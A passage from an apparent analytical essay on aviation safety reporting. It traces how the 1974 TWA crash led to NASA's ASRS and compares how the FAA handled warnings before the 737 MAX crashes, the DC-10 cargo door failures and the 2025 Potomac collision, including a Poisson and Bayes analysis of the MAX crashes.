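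The NTSB found that United had contacted the FAA's tower at Dulles, although later accounts often say the airline kept the warning to itself, and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes the incident as "shared within company only". United's representative came away thinking that controllers would in future issue this clearance about 30 miles from the airport and follow flights on radar when they had time. The airline also showed the chart to several of its pilots, who all read it correctly. It therefore saw no need to recommend anything to the FAA, and sent its crews a notice reminding them to check every minimum altitude before descending.

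Linda Connell, who directed the reporting system until 2018, gives a harsher account in *Secret is safe*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association. She recalls that United had told the FAA about its crews' confusion and that the agency "didn't know what to do with the information".

United's conclusion was reasonable based on one report. When one captain misreads a chart that several colleagues read correctly, it looks like a fluke, and Kingdon expected people to see a single event that way. The warnings from the Air Force and TWA suggested it was not a fluke. The FAA had heard from all three organisations, apparently in different offices, but nobody there had put the warnings together.

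### A regulator that could punish

At the NTSB's public hearing in early 1975, witnesses testified that pilots and controllers kept quiet about unsafe conditions because they feared punishment, and recommended a reporting system with immunity. According to NASA's briefing, the military and the airlines had already seen the value of voluntary reports during the Second World War, and the need for a national system came up in the 1958 hearings on the creation of the FAA. Quesada had ended an earlier immunity scheme in 1959.

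The FAA announced its own programme in April 1975, before the board had finished its report, and set out the terms in a circular, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975). If anyone involved in a violation reported it within five days, the FAA would waive disciplinary action against everyone involved. The waiver did not cover accidents, crimes, recklessness, gross negligence or wilful misconduct. The agency admitted in the circular that many incidents might go unreported because people feared enforcement, but it still asked them to send their reports to the FAA. It offered anonymity only on request and only as far as the law allowed, and the form had spaces for a name and signature.

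By AOPA's account, the programme had received no reports after six months. Eric Eisenbraun writes in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, a law review article, that the underlying difficulty was that the FAA both wrote the rules and punished people who broke them. The Air Line Pilots Association, the pilots' union, told the FAA that it could not receive the reports itself and proposed NASA instead. NASA had no power over pilots' licences. It also had its own reason to want the reports, because a group studying human performance at its Ames Research Center in California had already begun work on an anonymous scheme modelled on a military one.

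Connell credits James Dow, then the FAA's deputy administrator, with insisting on strong immunity despite resistance inside the government. The FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D* dates the agreement with NASA to 15 August 1975, less than four months after the first programme began, so the FAA must have seen the problem well before the six months were up.

NASA began receiving reports through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) on 15 April 1976. In the first quarter it received 1,464 reports and issued 130 alert bulletins, 108 of which drew a response from the FAA or others, according to the technical paper *NASA aviation safety reporting system*.

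Eisenbraun asks in a subtitle whether immunity is "the vital provision", and comparing the FAA and NASA programmes offers a rough test. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1976), the circular that moved the reports to NASA, kept the terms of the waiver much the same as the year before. The main changes were who opened the reports and how soon the reporter's name was removed. If the same immunity brought in no reports at the FAA and hundreds a month at NASA, then immunity was not enough without a recipient whom pilots trusted. The comparison is imperfect because NASA also had an advisory committee that included unions and industry groups, which promoted the system to their members. The claim that the FAA received no reports also comes from a recollection published decades later.

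The crash alone would probably have brought several of the other reforms that followed. The FAA's *Boeing 727-231*, its account of the accident, lists a requirement for ground proximity warning systems in airliners, altitude limits in approach clearances, and software to warn controllers when an aircraft strays from its altitude. The FAA also had the charts redrawn. The deaths created the pressure to act, but the reporting system, unlike these measures, also depended on the earlier United near miss. That incident gave the system its purpose by proving that a warning had existed and had not reached the people who needed it.

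### From a report to a warning

Anyone can file a report. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), an anniversary issue of the system's newsletter, lists 8,846 reports received in February 2026. Airline and air-taxi pilots sent 4,695 of these, pilots of mostly small private aircraft 1,418 and flight attendants 1,302. Controllers, mechanics, dispatchers, military personnel and others sent the rest. People file on paper or online, or their airline forwards a report they have already made to it. According to AOPA, about 42 per cent of reports involve no broken rule.

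Two analysts, who are experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, read each report within five working days and decide which reports need fuller study. If a pilot, a flight attendant and a controller have all reported the same event, the analysts combine their accounts into one record. For the reports they study further, they may telephone the reporter to clarify a point. They then code the record with a fixed vocabulary so that a later search can find similar events even if people described them differently.

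The reporter's name and contact details are on a strip at the top of the form. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it to the reporter as a receipt, keeping no copy. Staff also delete other details that could identify someone, which is why many incidents in the public database list the airport as "ZZZ". They then destroy the original. Names survive only in reports of crimes, which the 1976 circular told NASA to pass to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents, which it told NASA to pass to the NTSB and the FAA.

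The receipt matters if the FAA learns of the violation some other way. The agency can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal that the person lacked the competence to fly.
- The FAA has not found the same person in violation during the previous five years.
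- The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the time when they should have known about it.

Protection is narrower now than in 1976, when one timely report covered everyone involved, including people who had not filed one. Today, anyone seeking protection has to show a report of their own.

When a report describes a hazard that needs prompt attention, NASA sends a warning, without identifying the reporter, to whoever can remove the hazard. It issues an Alert Bulletin for urgent hazards and a For Your Information notice for less urgent ones, and it discusses the most important ones with the FAA in a monthly call. NASA cannot order anyone to act, and reports of close calls can accumulate without anyone acting on them, as they did near Washington before the 2025 collision.

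In 2023 NASA sent the FAA a For Your Information notice about Gipper, a radio beacon in airspace that Chicago controllers handle. The pilots' chart and the controllers' chart gave different directions for the holding pattern, the racetrack-shaped path that pilots sometimes have to fly near a beacon. An FAA office confirmed the discrepancy, told the Chicago control centre and replied that it should have the charts corrected by 5 October 2023. Pilots and controllers had also worked from different understandings of the same procedure at Dulles in 1974, but this time somebody reported the difference before an accident exposed it.

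Sometimes several people have to report the same problem before it is fixed. Pilots over the California desert complained of blinding light from the mirrors of a solar power plant, which the FAA had approved. When the plant did not need all its heat, its operators had been turning some mirrors away, which reflected sunlight into the sky at random. NASA issued an alert, and the notifications also reached the California Energy Commission. AOPA reports that the plant eventually changed how it positioned the mirrors, and the complaints died down.

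### Many small events in place of a few crashes

A particular kind of airline accident may happen only once in several years, so investigators have one crew, one aircraft and one set of weather conditions to study and must guess which of these mattered. The misunderstandings that lead to the accident happen more often and usually end in a safe landing. A reporting system that collects them and describes them in the same terms gives analysts evidence they would otherwise get only from a run of crashes. If several crews report misreading the same chart in the same way, the fault is probably in the chart. If such a system had existed in October 1974, an analyst could have compared United's report with the concerns of the Air Force and TWA.

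Few people hear of near misses, so these incidents do not lead Congress to legislate as the collisions of the 1950s did. Reporting tends to produce changes that officials can make under their existing powers, such as correcting a chart, clarifying a phrase or repainting a taxiway. From 2014 to 2023, NASA's alerts most often concerned airport facilities, followed by aircraft systems.

Analysts also learn less from each additional report, as Birkland noted of accidents in fields where they are common. In its first quarter the ASRS issued one alert for every 11 reports. From 2014 to 2023, according to NASA's briefing, it received about 928,000 reports and issued 1,556 alerts, or one for roughly every 600. Some of this drop is due to easier online filing, and people may now report smaller matters than they did in 1976. Most reports today are therefore useful, if at all, as background that helps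 analysts recognise something new.

NASA credits the ASRS with a part in several large reforms, some more convincingly than others. It says the system contributed considerably to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars pilots from non-essential activity during critical phases of flight. It also says the TCAS collision-avoidance system "had ASRS beginnings", but engineers had been working on such a device since 1956. AOPA credits the ASRS with helping to show that controllers should state an altitude when they clear a flight for an approach. But the NTSB was already listing that change among the FAA's responses to the TWA crash by November 1975, five months before NASA received its first ASRS report, so the ASRS can at most have helped to refine it.

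The system has lasted fifty years, through several revisions of the FAA's agreement with NASA, and Britain, Canada, Brazil and Japan have set up similar systems. When NASA invited public comment on the programme in 2025, some pilots worried about cuts. Wiles wrote for AOPA, in *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, that the association understood the request to be part of a routine review.

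### What the counts cannot show

The ASRS received about 3,000 reports a year in its early days and 32,000 a year by 1997, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997). In 2023 it received 106,087. By April 2026 it was generally receiving more than 10,000 a month, and its total had passed 2.3 million. These counts do not directly measure how dangerous flying is, because they depend on how many hazards arise and on how many people notice them, know about the system, and think a report is worth the trouble.

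NASA receives several thousand reports a year of aircraft leaving their assigned altitude, and it warns users of the data that these may be more than half of all such events or only a small fraction. Without knowing the fraction, an analyst cannot work out a rate, even with an exact count of flights. People who compile databases of AI incidents have the same problem.

Trends in report counts are also hard to interpret, because a fall can mean fewer hazards or less reporting. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (ACSF, 2025) gives an example from a similar programme for smaller operators. The programme's members filed 210 reports in January 2025 and 146 in June, and the regulatory violations among them fell from six to none. The foundation suggested that safety might have improved, that winter weather and holiday traffic might have raised the January figure, or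 that people might have reported less. AIN (2025), an aviation news service, thought the last explanation might be the most likely, because reports to NASA stayed high over the same months.

Reports also depend on someone noticing the mistake. The United crew discovered theirs only because they reviewed the chart after landing. If they hadn't, the flight would have seemed normal to everyone and they would have reported nothing.

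The database can show that something happens, and often why. One credible report is enough to show that a chart can mislead a pilot. But the number of reports doesn't measure how often something happens. PRISM's *SafetyWire* (2026), a trade newsletter, cites NASA data showing six reported near mid-air collisions at Burbank, California, since the start of 2021. That count justifies a closer look at Burbank, but it doesn't show whether the airport is more dangerous than one with three such reports.

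### Airline programmes, recorded data and the fall in accidents

Airlines later set up their own versions of the ASRS, known as Aviation Safety Action Partnership (ASAP) programmes. Under an agreement between an airline, its pilots' union and the FAA, pilots report to their employer and receive limited immunity. The airline can then fix problems specific to its own routes and training. According to NASA's history, fear of liability can distort an investigation inside a company, managers may want to suppress an embarrassing finding, and other airlines learn nothing unless the company shares its data. United's 1974 programme had this last flaw. Most airline programmes now support sharing with the ASRS, and airlines can send their reports to NASA electronically.

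Flight-data monitoring does not depend on anyone noticing a mistake or choosing to report it. Airlines copy the data recorded on each flight, and software picks out abnormal events, such as an approach flown too fast or too steep. Analysts can then divide the number of these events by the number of flights monitored to get a true rate, which voluntary reports do not provide. But the recordings rarely show why a crew did something, so airlines also need written reports. Since 2007 the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) programme has combined both kinds of data from many airlines with the FAA's own records.

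The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a joint industry and government body formed in the late 1990s, uses such data to choose which hazards to address and agree on remedies before a crash forces it to act. Air Freight News reported that early in 2023, after a run of alarming incidents, the FAA's acting head, Billy Nolen, asked the team to look through the data for "other incidents that resemble ones we have seen in recent weeks".

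According to the FAA, the risk of death on American commercial flights fell by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008. The agency credits the safety team's work, new aircraft, new regulations and other activities, but does not say how much each contributed. The trend could also have begun before the team existed, because better engines, simulators and warning devices were spreading through the fleet at the same time.

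The evidence suggests that equipment did more than incident reporting to prevent the type of accident that killed the people on Flight 514. According to the FAA's account of the crash, ground proximity warning systems and their successors helped to cut the rate at which crews flew sound aircraft into the ground from one in three million flights to less than one in 20 million. The FAA had ordered airlines to fit the first of these systems by December 1975, before NASA received any incident reports. The alarm works even when the crew has misread its chart and the controller has not noticed.

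Reporting has probably done more where the remedy is a change of wording, training or airspace, because in those cases officials first have to learn that a problem exists. NASA concedes that the accidents reporting has prevented are "unknowable", but smaller effects are easier to check. The FAA lowered the traffic pattern at Van Nuys airport by 200 feet to keep aircraft there away from arrivals at neighbouring Burbank. Early results showed fewer collision-avoidance (TCAS) alerts in airliner cockpits, and the agency made the change permanent in January 2026.

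## Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, 2018 and 2019

By 2018 fatal airline accidents in the United States had become so rare that the FAA seldom had two alike to compare. The FAA's *Status of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019), its testimony to Congress that May, reports one passenger death on American airlines in ten years and more than 90 million flights. But two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, a model that entered service in May 2017, crashed within five months of each other, one in Indonesia and one in Ethiopia, killing all 346 people aboard. In both crashes, flight-control software pushed the nose down because a single sensor was giving a false reading. The FAA largely understood the fault after the first crash, but it grounded the model only after the second.

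### One sensor and a hidden system

The MAX was a new version of the 737, which the FAA first certified in 1967. Its engines were larger and sat further forward than those on earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the MAX handle like those models, so that pilots could switch to it without simulator training. MCAS worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. If a sensor showed the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

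The aircraft had two of these angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that one read too high, MCAS lowered the nose in normal flight. A pilot could counter this with a switch on the control column, but MCAS started again a few seconds later. The remedy was an existing emergency procedure for a runaway stabilizer, in which pilots cut power to the stabilizer's motor and turn a wheel by hand.

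The procedure works only if the crew recognises the problem quickly. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation. The pilot judged the result "catastrophic". In its guidance, the FAA expected pilots to react to a runaway stabilizer in four seconds. Boeing could find no record of telling the FAA about the test, and it persuaded the agency to leave MCAS out of the flight crew manual.

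### Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian 302

In the first known failure, on 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew had trouble controlling the pitch of their MAX after mechanics had installed a faulty angle-of-attack sensor. They landed safely, but their defect report was incomplete, and nobody repaired the fault. The next morning the same aircraft left Jakarta as Flight 610 and crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes later, killing all 189 people aboard. Indonesian accident investigator KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) attributes the loss of control to MCAS acting on that one sensor. AVweb's *Faulty Design, Weak Pilot Training and Maintenance Lapses Caused 737 MAX Crash* reports that the investigators also faulted the maintenance and the crew's training and teamwork.

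On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa for Nairobi, killing all 157 aboard. As on the Lion Air flight, one sensor gave a false reading and MCAS pushed the nose down. The NTSB concluded that an object, most likely a bird, had broken off the sensor's vane. Ethiopia's investigators did not accept this, but on either account its failure had a different cause from that of Lion Air's sensor, which a repair shop had miscalibrated. Better calibration might therefore have prevented the Lion Air crash but not the Ethiopian one, although both had the same underlying cause in the aircraft's design.

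Investigators still disagree about how far the Ethiopian crew contributed. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports the NTSB's view that the crew could have recovered by following the procedures available at the time. France's investigation bureau, the BEA (2023), agreed with the Ethiopian investigators about MCAS but criticised their analysis of the crew's performance, particularly before MCAS activated. At a House hearing in December 2019, the committee's senior Republican, Sam Graves, noted that the pilots had turned the system back on and that the aircraft had reached about 500 miles an hour, a speed at which the wheel is very hard to turn by hand. He thought they were overwhelmed, and blamed the airline's government owners for putting them in that cockpit. Even if he was right about the training, Boeing and the FAA had relied on every crew at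 every airline to compensate for a design fault.

### What Boeing and the FAA did between the crashes

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to deal with a runaway stabilizer. The directive did not mention MCAS by name. Boeing sent airlines a description of the system soon afterwards, four months before the Ethiopian crash, but regulators did not require formal training on it.

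Boeing began redesigning the software at once, and the FAA expected the new version by July 2019. Meanwhile Boeing delivered nearly 150 more of the aircraft. In December it told the FAA that it had reviewed its development of MCAS and found no breach of the rules, although its engineers had never analysed some combinations of sensor failure. In January it proposed that pilots need only read about the revised system, arguing that the differences from the older 737 did not affect "pilot knowledge, skills, abilities, or flight safety". In February an FAA office drafted its own review, which also found no breach. That month Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of safety, told two leading members of the House committee that the Lion Air accident was a "one-off".

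### The FAA's estimate of further crashes

On 3 December 2018, FAA engineers estimated that if MCAS stayed as it was and the emergency directive remained in force, there would be more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths during the life of a fleet they expected to reach 4,800 aircraft. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure gives the fleet life as 30 years, or one crash every two years. ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing’s 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights*, a reposted Wall Street Journal report, gives 30 to 45 years and quotes a spokesman's view that such analyses tend to overstate the risk. Bahrami told the committee's staff he was not familiar with the details of the estimate, and the committee never learned which senior officials had seen it.

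The FAA's estimate of 15 crashes among 4,800 aircraft over 30 years helps to explain why it let the MAX keep flying. The estimate works out at one crash for every 9,600 years of service by a single aircraft. Roughly 310 aircraft were flying on average during the 132 days between the two accidents, which adds up to about 110 aircraft-years, so the estimate implied a chance of a little over 1 per cent of another MCAS crash in that time. From early December to the end of July, when the fix was due, the chance was about 3 per cent. Officials could see that as a small risk for a short time, but it was far above the limit for certifying new designs. Peter DeFazio, the committee's chairman, pointed out that a catastrophic failure is supposed to have odds of about one in a billion, which the rules apply to each hour of flight. If each MAX flew ten hours a day, the FAA's estimate was nearly 30 times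 that.

The estimate assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly when MCAS misfired. DeFazio challenged this assumption at the December hearing, recorded in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). By then MCAS had misfired on three known flights, and one crew had recovered. When the estimate was made, it had misfired on only two, and one of those crews had died. If 99 crews in 100 could cope, the chance of losing at least one aircraft in two misfires was about 2 per cent. The FAA could argue that the Lion Air pilots had not had its directive and that later crews would. The Ethiopian crash was the first real test of that argument. If the 99 per cent assumption was right, the chance of losing at least two aircraft in three misfires was about one in 3,400.

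### Three days in March

After the second crash, most regulators other than the FAA grounded the MAX because the crash resembled the first. China did so on 11 March, and by the next day Australia, Britain, France, Germany and Singapore, among others, had followed. On 11 March the FAA acknowledged reports of similarities with the Lion Air crash but said it had no data from which to draw conclusions. On the evening of 12 March its acting head, Dan Elwell, said the agency's review showed "no systemic performance issues".

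On the morning of 13 March, Boeing asked Bahrami to join an urgent call. Its staff overlaid a satellite-derived trace of the Ethiopian flight on the trace of the Lion Air flight and explained how similar they were. They also reported that investigators had found a part at the crash site showing that the flaps were retracted, the condition in which MCAS operates. Bahrami told the committee's staff that he walked to Elwell's office and said, "we need to ground the fleet". The grounding order came at three that afternoon. There were 387 of the aircraft worldwide, 74 of them with US airlines, and the FAA kept them grounded for 20 months.

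### Pattern against chance

Kingdon points out that a second event makes the first harder to dismiss as a fluke. Calculating how much harder, for two crashes so close together, requires the number of flights, the normal accident rate and a rough estimate of how dangerous a defective design would be.

By the committee's figures, the fleet grew from nothing in May 2017 to about 240 aircraft at the Lion Air crash and 387 at the Ethiopian one. If it grew steadily between those dates and each aircraft flew five times a day, the MAX had made about 500,000 flights by the second crash, three-fifths of them before the first. The FAA's testimony implies a normal rate of one fatal accident in 90 million flights, or 0.011 per million, but that is the record of American airlines, and neither crash involved one. A round figure of 0.2 per million is closer to the worldwide experience of large jets, so it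 is a fairer basis for judging whether the crashes could have been chance.

If accidents happen independently at a constant rate, the number in any period follows a Poisson distribution. When λ accidents are expected, the probability of exactly k is λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!. At a rate of 0.2 accidents per million flights, the expected number in 500,000 flights is λ = 0.1. The chance of no accident is then e^(−0.1), or 90.5 per cent, the chance of exactly one is 9.0 per cent, and the chance of two or more is about 0.5 per cent.

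The probability that the aircraft was defective also depends on how likely a defect was to begin with. Suppose an observer thought in 2017 that a new airliner had a 5 per cent chance of a serious hidden flaw, one that would cause two crashes in 500,000 flights on average. Under Bayes' rule, the observer updates the odds of a defect by multiplying them by the probability of the evidence if there is a defect, divided by its probability if there is none. Exactly one crash has a probability of 27 per cent with the defect and 9 per cent without it, so the odds triple. Exactly two crashes have a probability of 27 per cent with it and 0.45 per cent without it, so the odds rise sixtyfold.

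| Normal rate per million flights | Accidents expected | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least two | Belief in a defect after exactly one | Belief after exactly two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (worldwide, rounded) | 0.1 | 9.5% | 0.5% | 14% | 76% |
| 0.011 (American airlines) | 0.0056 | 0.55% | 0.0015% | 72% | 99.9% |

With the worldwide accident rate as the baseline, a defect is unlikely after one crash and becomes the best explanation after the second, whereas with the American rate one crash is enough. A regulator used to almost no accidents should therefore become suspicious after fewer of them, provided that the airlines concerned resemble its own. Lion Air's crash came after only about 300,000 flights, so a calculation made that day with the worldwide rate would have given about a 25 per cent chance of a defect. The 14 per cent in the table assumes that all 500,000 flights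 had passed with only one crash.

The model's largest omission is the content of the accidents. It only counts crashes, so two with nothing in common would have the same effect as two with matching traces. If unrelated accidents had a one in 100 chance of producing traces that similar, the match alone would raise the belief in a defect from 76 per cent to more than 99. Recorder data from a single crash can raise it as much. Stephen Dickson, a later FAA administrator, told Congress in writing that the agency had already decided to require a design change when it issued its directive in November 2018. It did not need statistics to believe in the defect, but it lacked evidence that its temporary remedy would fail until the second crash.

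Counting crashes can miss a real defect. At five flights a day per aircraft, the FAA's estimate of 15 crashes comes to about 0.06 per million flights, well below the worldwide rate for accidents from all causes. Someone who initially saw a 5 per cent chance of a flaw that size would raise it to only about 8 per cent after two crashes, based on the count alone, so finding the flaw would take an investigation of the mechanism.

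Other omissions make chance look like a less likely explanation than it is. The calculation picks out the MAX because it had already crashed twice, but many types were in service and any of them could have had two accidents. Among 20 types that each made 500,000 flights at the worldwide accident rate, the chance that at least one would have two accidents is about 9 per cent. Accident rates also differ between airlines, so the rate was not constant. Leaving out the Lion Air flight of 28 October has the opposite effect, because that flight, though nobody died on it, is as informative about MCAS as either crash.

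### The 2020 Act

On 5 October 2018, 24 days before the Lion Air crash, a new law from Congress encouraged the FAA to make fuller use of delegation, under which a manufacturer's own employees check its designs on the agency's behalf. It is therefore hard to argue that the later reform would have happened without the crashes. An earlier warning had not led to similar reform. In 2013 the FAA grounded another Boeing aircraft, the 787, after two battery fires, and the NTSB found inadequate testing, lax FAA oversight and flawed technical assumptions. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure saw "striking parallels" with the MAX. The fires killed nobody, and Congress did not rewrite the certification rules afterwards.

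The committee opened its investigation within days of the Ethiopian crash. Its strongest argument for a new law was that reviews had found the aircraft compliant with the existing rules, so enforcing those rules would not have prevented two crashes in five months. The argument weakened slightly in January 2021, when Boeing admitted in a settlement with prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. By then the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act was law, as part of a spending bill that President Donald Trump signed on 27 December 2020.

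Several of its provisions answer particular failures in the MAX case:

- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command, and must report later changes to it.
- The FAA must approve the individual company employees who do certification work for it.
- The FAA must revise its rules on safety assessments, including what they assume about pilots' reactions.
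- Manufacturers must adopt safety management systems, which are formal procedures for finding and controlling hazards.
- FAA engineers and inspectors get a voluntary programme for reporting safety concerns inside the agency.

The victims' families kept up the push for reform. Nadia Milleron and Michael Stumo, whose daughter Samya died on the Ethiopian flight, had a statement in the record of a May 2019 U.S. House hearing, two months after the crash. Paul Njoroge, who lost his wife, three children and mother-in-law, also testified. Relatives sat through the hearings, met FAA leaders and kept lobbying after the Act passed. Eight Americans died on Flight 302, and their families could press their own representatives in a way that most of the Lion Air families, who were Indonesian, could not. The second crash therefore added a group of advocates, and some of its effect on Congress came from who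 was aboard. DeFazio also provided continuity. He told the December hearing that after the earlier crash of a ValuJet airliner, he had worked to end the FAA's duty to promote the industry it regulates.

Implementation has been slow and partial. Soon after the Act, the Transportation Department's Inspector General released an audit with 14 recommendations on the FAA's certification work and its oversight of Boeing, according to HSToday. The auditors doubted that the existing structure could identify high-risk problems at the company. The FAA issued its rule on safety management systems in April 2024, but manufacturers have until 2027 to comply fully. It issued a rule on safety assessments in August 2024. An expert panel required by the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing's senior managers and the rest of its staff were disconnected on safety. A month earlier, a fuselage panel had blown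 out of an Alaska Airlines MAX because workers had not refitted its bolts. This was a production failure, which a law about design approval was poorly placed to prevent.

Congress has already relaxed one provision of the 2020 Act. It barred the FAA from certifying airliners after December 2022 unless they had a modern system for ranking cockpit alerts. Two more versions of the MAX missed the deadline, and Congress exempted them although the victims' families objected, but it required Boeing to add safety features to the whole MAX fleet. In September 2025 the FAA again let Boeing issue some airworthiness certificates for the MAX, a power it had withheld since 2019. *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* (Inman, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) describes a bipartisan bill to speed up approval of electric air taxis. The bill would not repeal the 2020 Act, but by August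 2026 legislators were again talking about how long certification takes. The Act cannot pass the ten-year test before December 2030.

The technical fix looks more durable. Matthew Kiefer, a member of an independent review board, explained the new software at the December 2019 hearing. It compares the two sensors, shuts off the automatic system if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees, and limits how far that system can push the nose down. The FAA required simulator training before pilots returned to the MAX in late 2020.

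### The DC-10 cargo door

An earlier pair of accidents had followed a similar course. On 12 June 1972 the rear cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10 blew open over Windsor, Ontario. The sudden loss of pressure in the hold collapsed part of the cabin floor, which carried the control cables to the tail. The crew kept enough control to land at Detroit, and everyone survived. Investigators quickly found that a handler could force the door's outside handle shut even when the latches inside had not closed.

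FAA staff prepared a mandatory order, but the agency's head, John Shaffer, agreed by telephone with the president of the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, that the company would instead send airlines service bulletins, which airlines had no legal duty to follow. Two weeks after Windsor, Dan Applegate, an engineer at the subcontractor Convair, warned in a memo that DC-10 cargo doors would come open again within 20 years and that he expected this would usually destroy the aircraft. Convair did not pass the warning to the FAA.

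On 3 March 1974 the same type of door failed on a Turkish Airlines DC-10 shortly after it left Paris. This time the floor collapse cut off the crew's control, and all 346 people aboard died, the same number as in the two MAX crashes combined. The manufacturer's records wrongly showed that workers had strengthened the door's locking mechanism before delivery.

The FAA learned nearly everything it needed to know about the door from the Windsor incident, and about MCAS from the Lion Air flight recorder. In both cases officials adopted a stopgap that depended on people catching the fault each time, baggage handlers for the door and pilots for MCAS. Making the MAX directive mandatory did not ensure a better stopgap, since it left the software unchanged. The agency waited to require a permanent fix after the Lion Air crash killed 189 people, just as it had after Windsor, where no one died. After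 the Paris crash, the FAA required a redesigned door and, in 1975, ordered changes to wide-bodied jets so that their floors could survive a sudden loss of pressure in the hold. The NTSB had recommended vents for that purpose within a month of Windsor.

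## The 2025 Washington collision and the near misses before it

With the DC-10 and the 737 MAX, the FAA had in each case one serious event to learn from before the disaster that forced it to act. Near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, it had a long record of near misses between helicopters and airliners. After one in 2013, controllers proposed moving the helicopter route involved. In March 2025, the FAA closed the part of the route where a collision had killed 67 people about six weeks earlier.

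### The collision

At 8:48 p.m. on 29 January 2025, American Airlines Flight 5342, a regional jet arriving from Wichita, Kansas, collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter about 278 feet above the Potomac River. All 64 people on the jet and the helicopter's crew of three died. The helicopter was flying south along the river on Route 4, a charted helicopter route that passed beneath the approach to runway 33, and its pilot was taking an annual test of flying with night vision goggles. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) calls the collision the country's deadliest aviation accident since November 2001.

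According to the NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the controller had asked the airliner to switch from runway 1 to runway 33. About two minutes before the collision, he told the helicopter crew that a jet was circling to runway 33, but the word "circling" did not reach them over a poor radio link. The Army instructor replied that he had the jet in sight, although five aircraft were approaching from the south in the dark. He asked for visual separation, under which a pilot promises to watch another aircraft and stay clear of it, and the controller agreed.

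Twenty seconds before impact, with a conflict alert showing on his display, the controller asked again whether the crew could see the jet and told them to pass behind it. Someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone switch at that moment and blocked the words "pass behind that". The instructor again said he had the jet in sight. Helicopters and airliners used different radio frequencies, so neither crew could hear the other. The airliner's TCAS collision-avoidance system sounded "Traffic, traffic" 19 seconds before impact, but the callout didn't include the traffic's location. Below 900 feet, TCAS gives no instructions to climb or descend.

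In her testimony to Congress as NTSB chairwoman, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, Homendy (2026) ruled out fatigue, mechanical failure and a shortage of controllers. The tower had enough staff that night to give helicopters their own controller, but one person was handling both helicopters and airplanes, up to 12 aircraft at a time.

The NTSB listed the FAA's placement of helicopter Route 4 first among the causes. A helicopter over the east bank at the route's maximum height of 200 feet would pass only about 75 feet below an airliner on the normal descent to runway 33. That gap shrank if the helicopter drifted over the water, and the chart set no limit on how far it could go. The board also blamed the FAA's reliance on visual separation, the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the airliner, the tower's workload, and the Army's failure to warn its pilots about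 altimeter errors that could put them above the height limit.

### What the records held

After the collision, the ASIAS data-sharing programme searched its radar data for the airport and found 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and a commercial aircraft came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of them, the two were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

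Most of the encounters in the larger figure were probably routine, though news reports often count them all as near misses. Pilots using visual separation may legally pass that close, and radar data do not show whether they were doing so. The 85 closest encounters, all involving arriving airliners, are better evidence of danger. There was about one for every 11,000 take-offs and landings, or 0.009 per cent (the NTSB prints 0.004 per cent, which does not match its own totals).

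Several other databases held accounts from people who had been there:

| Record | Period | Close calls near the airport | Who could see them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' reports to their employers (ASAP) | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 | Airlines, ASIAS |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | January 2011 to August 2023 | 26 | FAA, ASIAS |
| Controllers' compulsory reports | March 2013 to March 2024 | 90 | FAA, ASIAS |
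| FAA near mid-air collision database | January 1987 to March 2021 | 30, not all known to involve helicopters | Public |
| NASA's reporting system (ASRS) | 1988 to 2024 | 33 | Public |
| Army near-miss reports | October 2019 to February 2025 | 0 | Army |

The same event may appear in more than one row, so adding the rows could count it more than once. The NTSB concluded that people had reported more than one close call a month in the four years before the collision.

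Many of these events had similar causes as well as similar settings. Pilots and controllers described helicopters above their height limit, garbled radio calls, one controller doing two jobs, and conflicts on the approach to runway 33. In one report to NASA, a helicopter crew said they had an airliner in sight and then appeared to turn into its path. In April 2024, nine months before the collision, an airline pilot told NASA that he had passed about 300 feet above a helicopter without a warning from controllers, and suggested timing arrivals to keep airliners and helicopters apart. By the strict definition, these near misses and the 2025 collision form a series.

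### Why the warnings led nowhere

In 2013, after a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same place, controllers at the airport formed a working group that proposed moving Route 4 east, over Interstate 295 and away from the runway 33 approach. Members recalled raising the idea again in later years and hearing little back from managers. One remembered being told that the route had to stay "due to continuity of government operations or security". The NTSB found no written record of the requests or of any reply.

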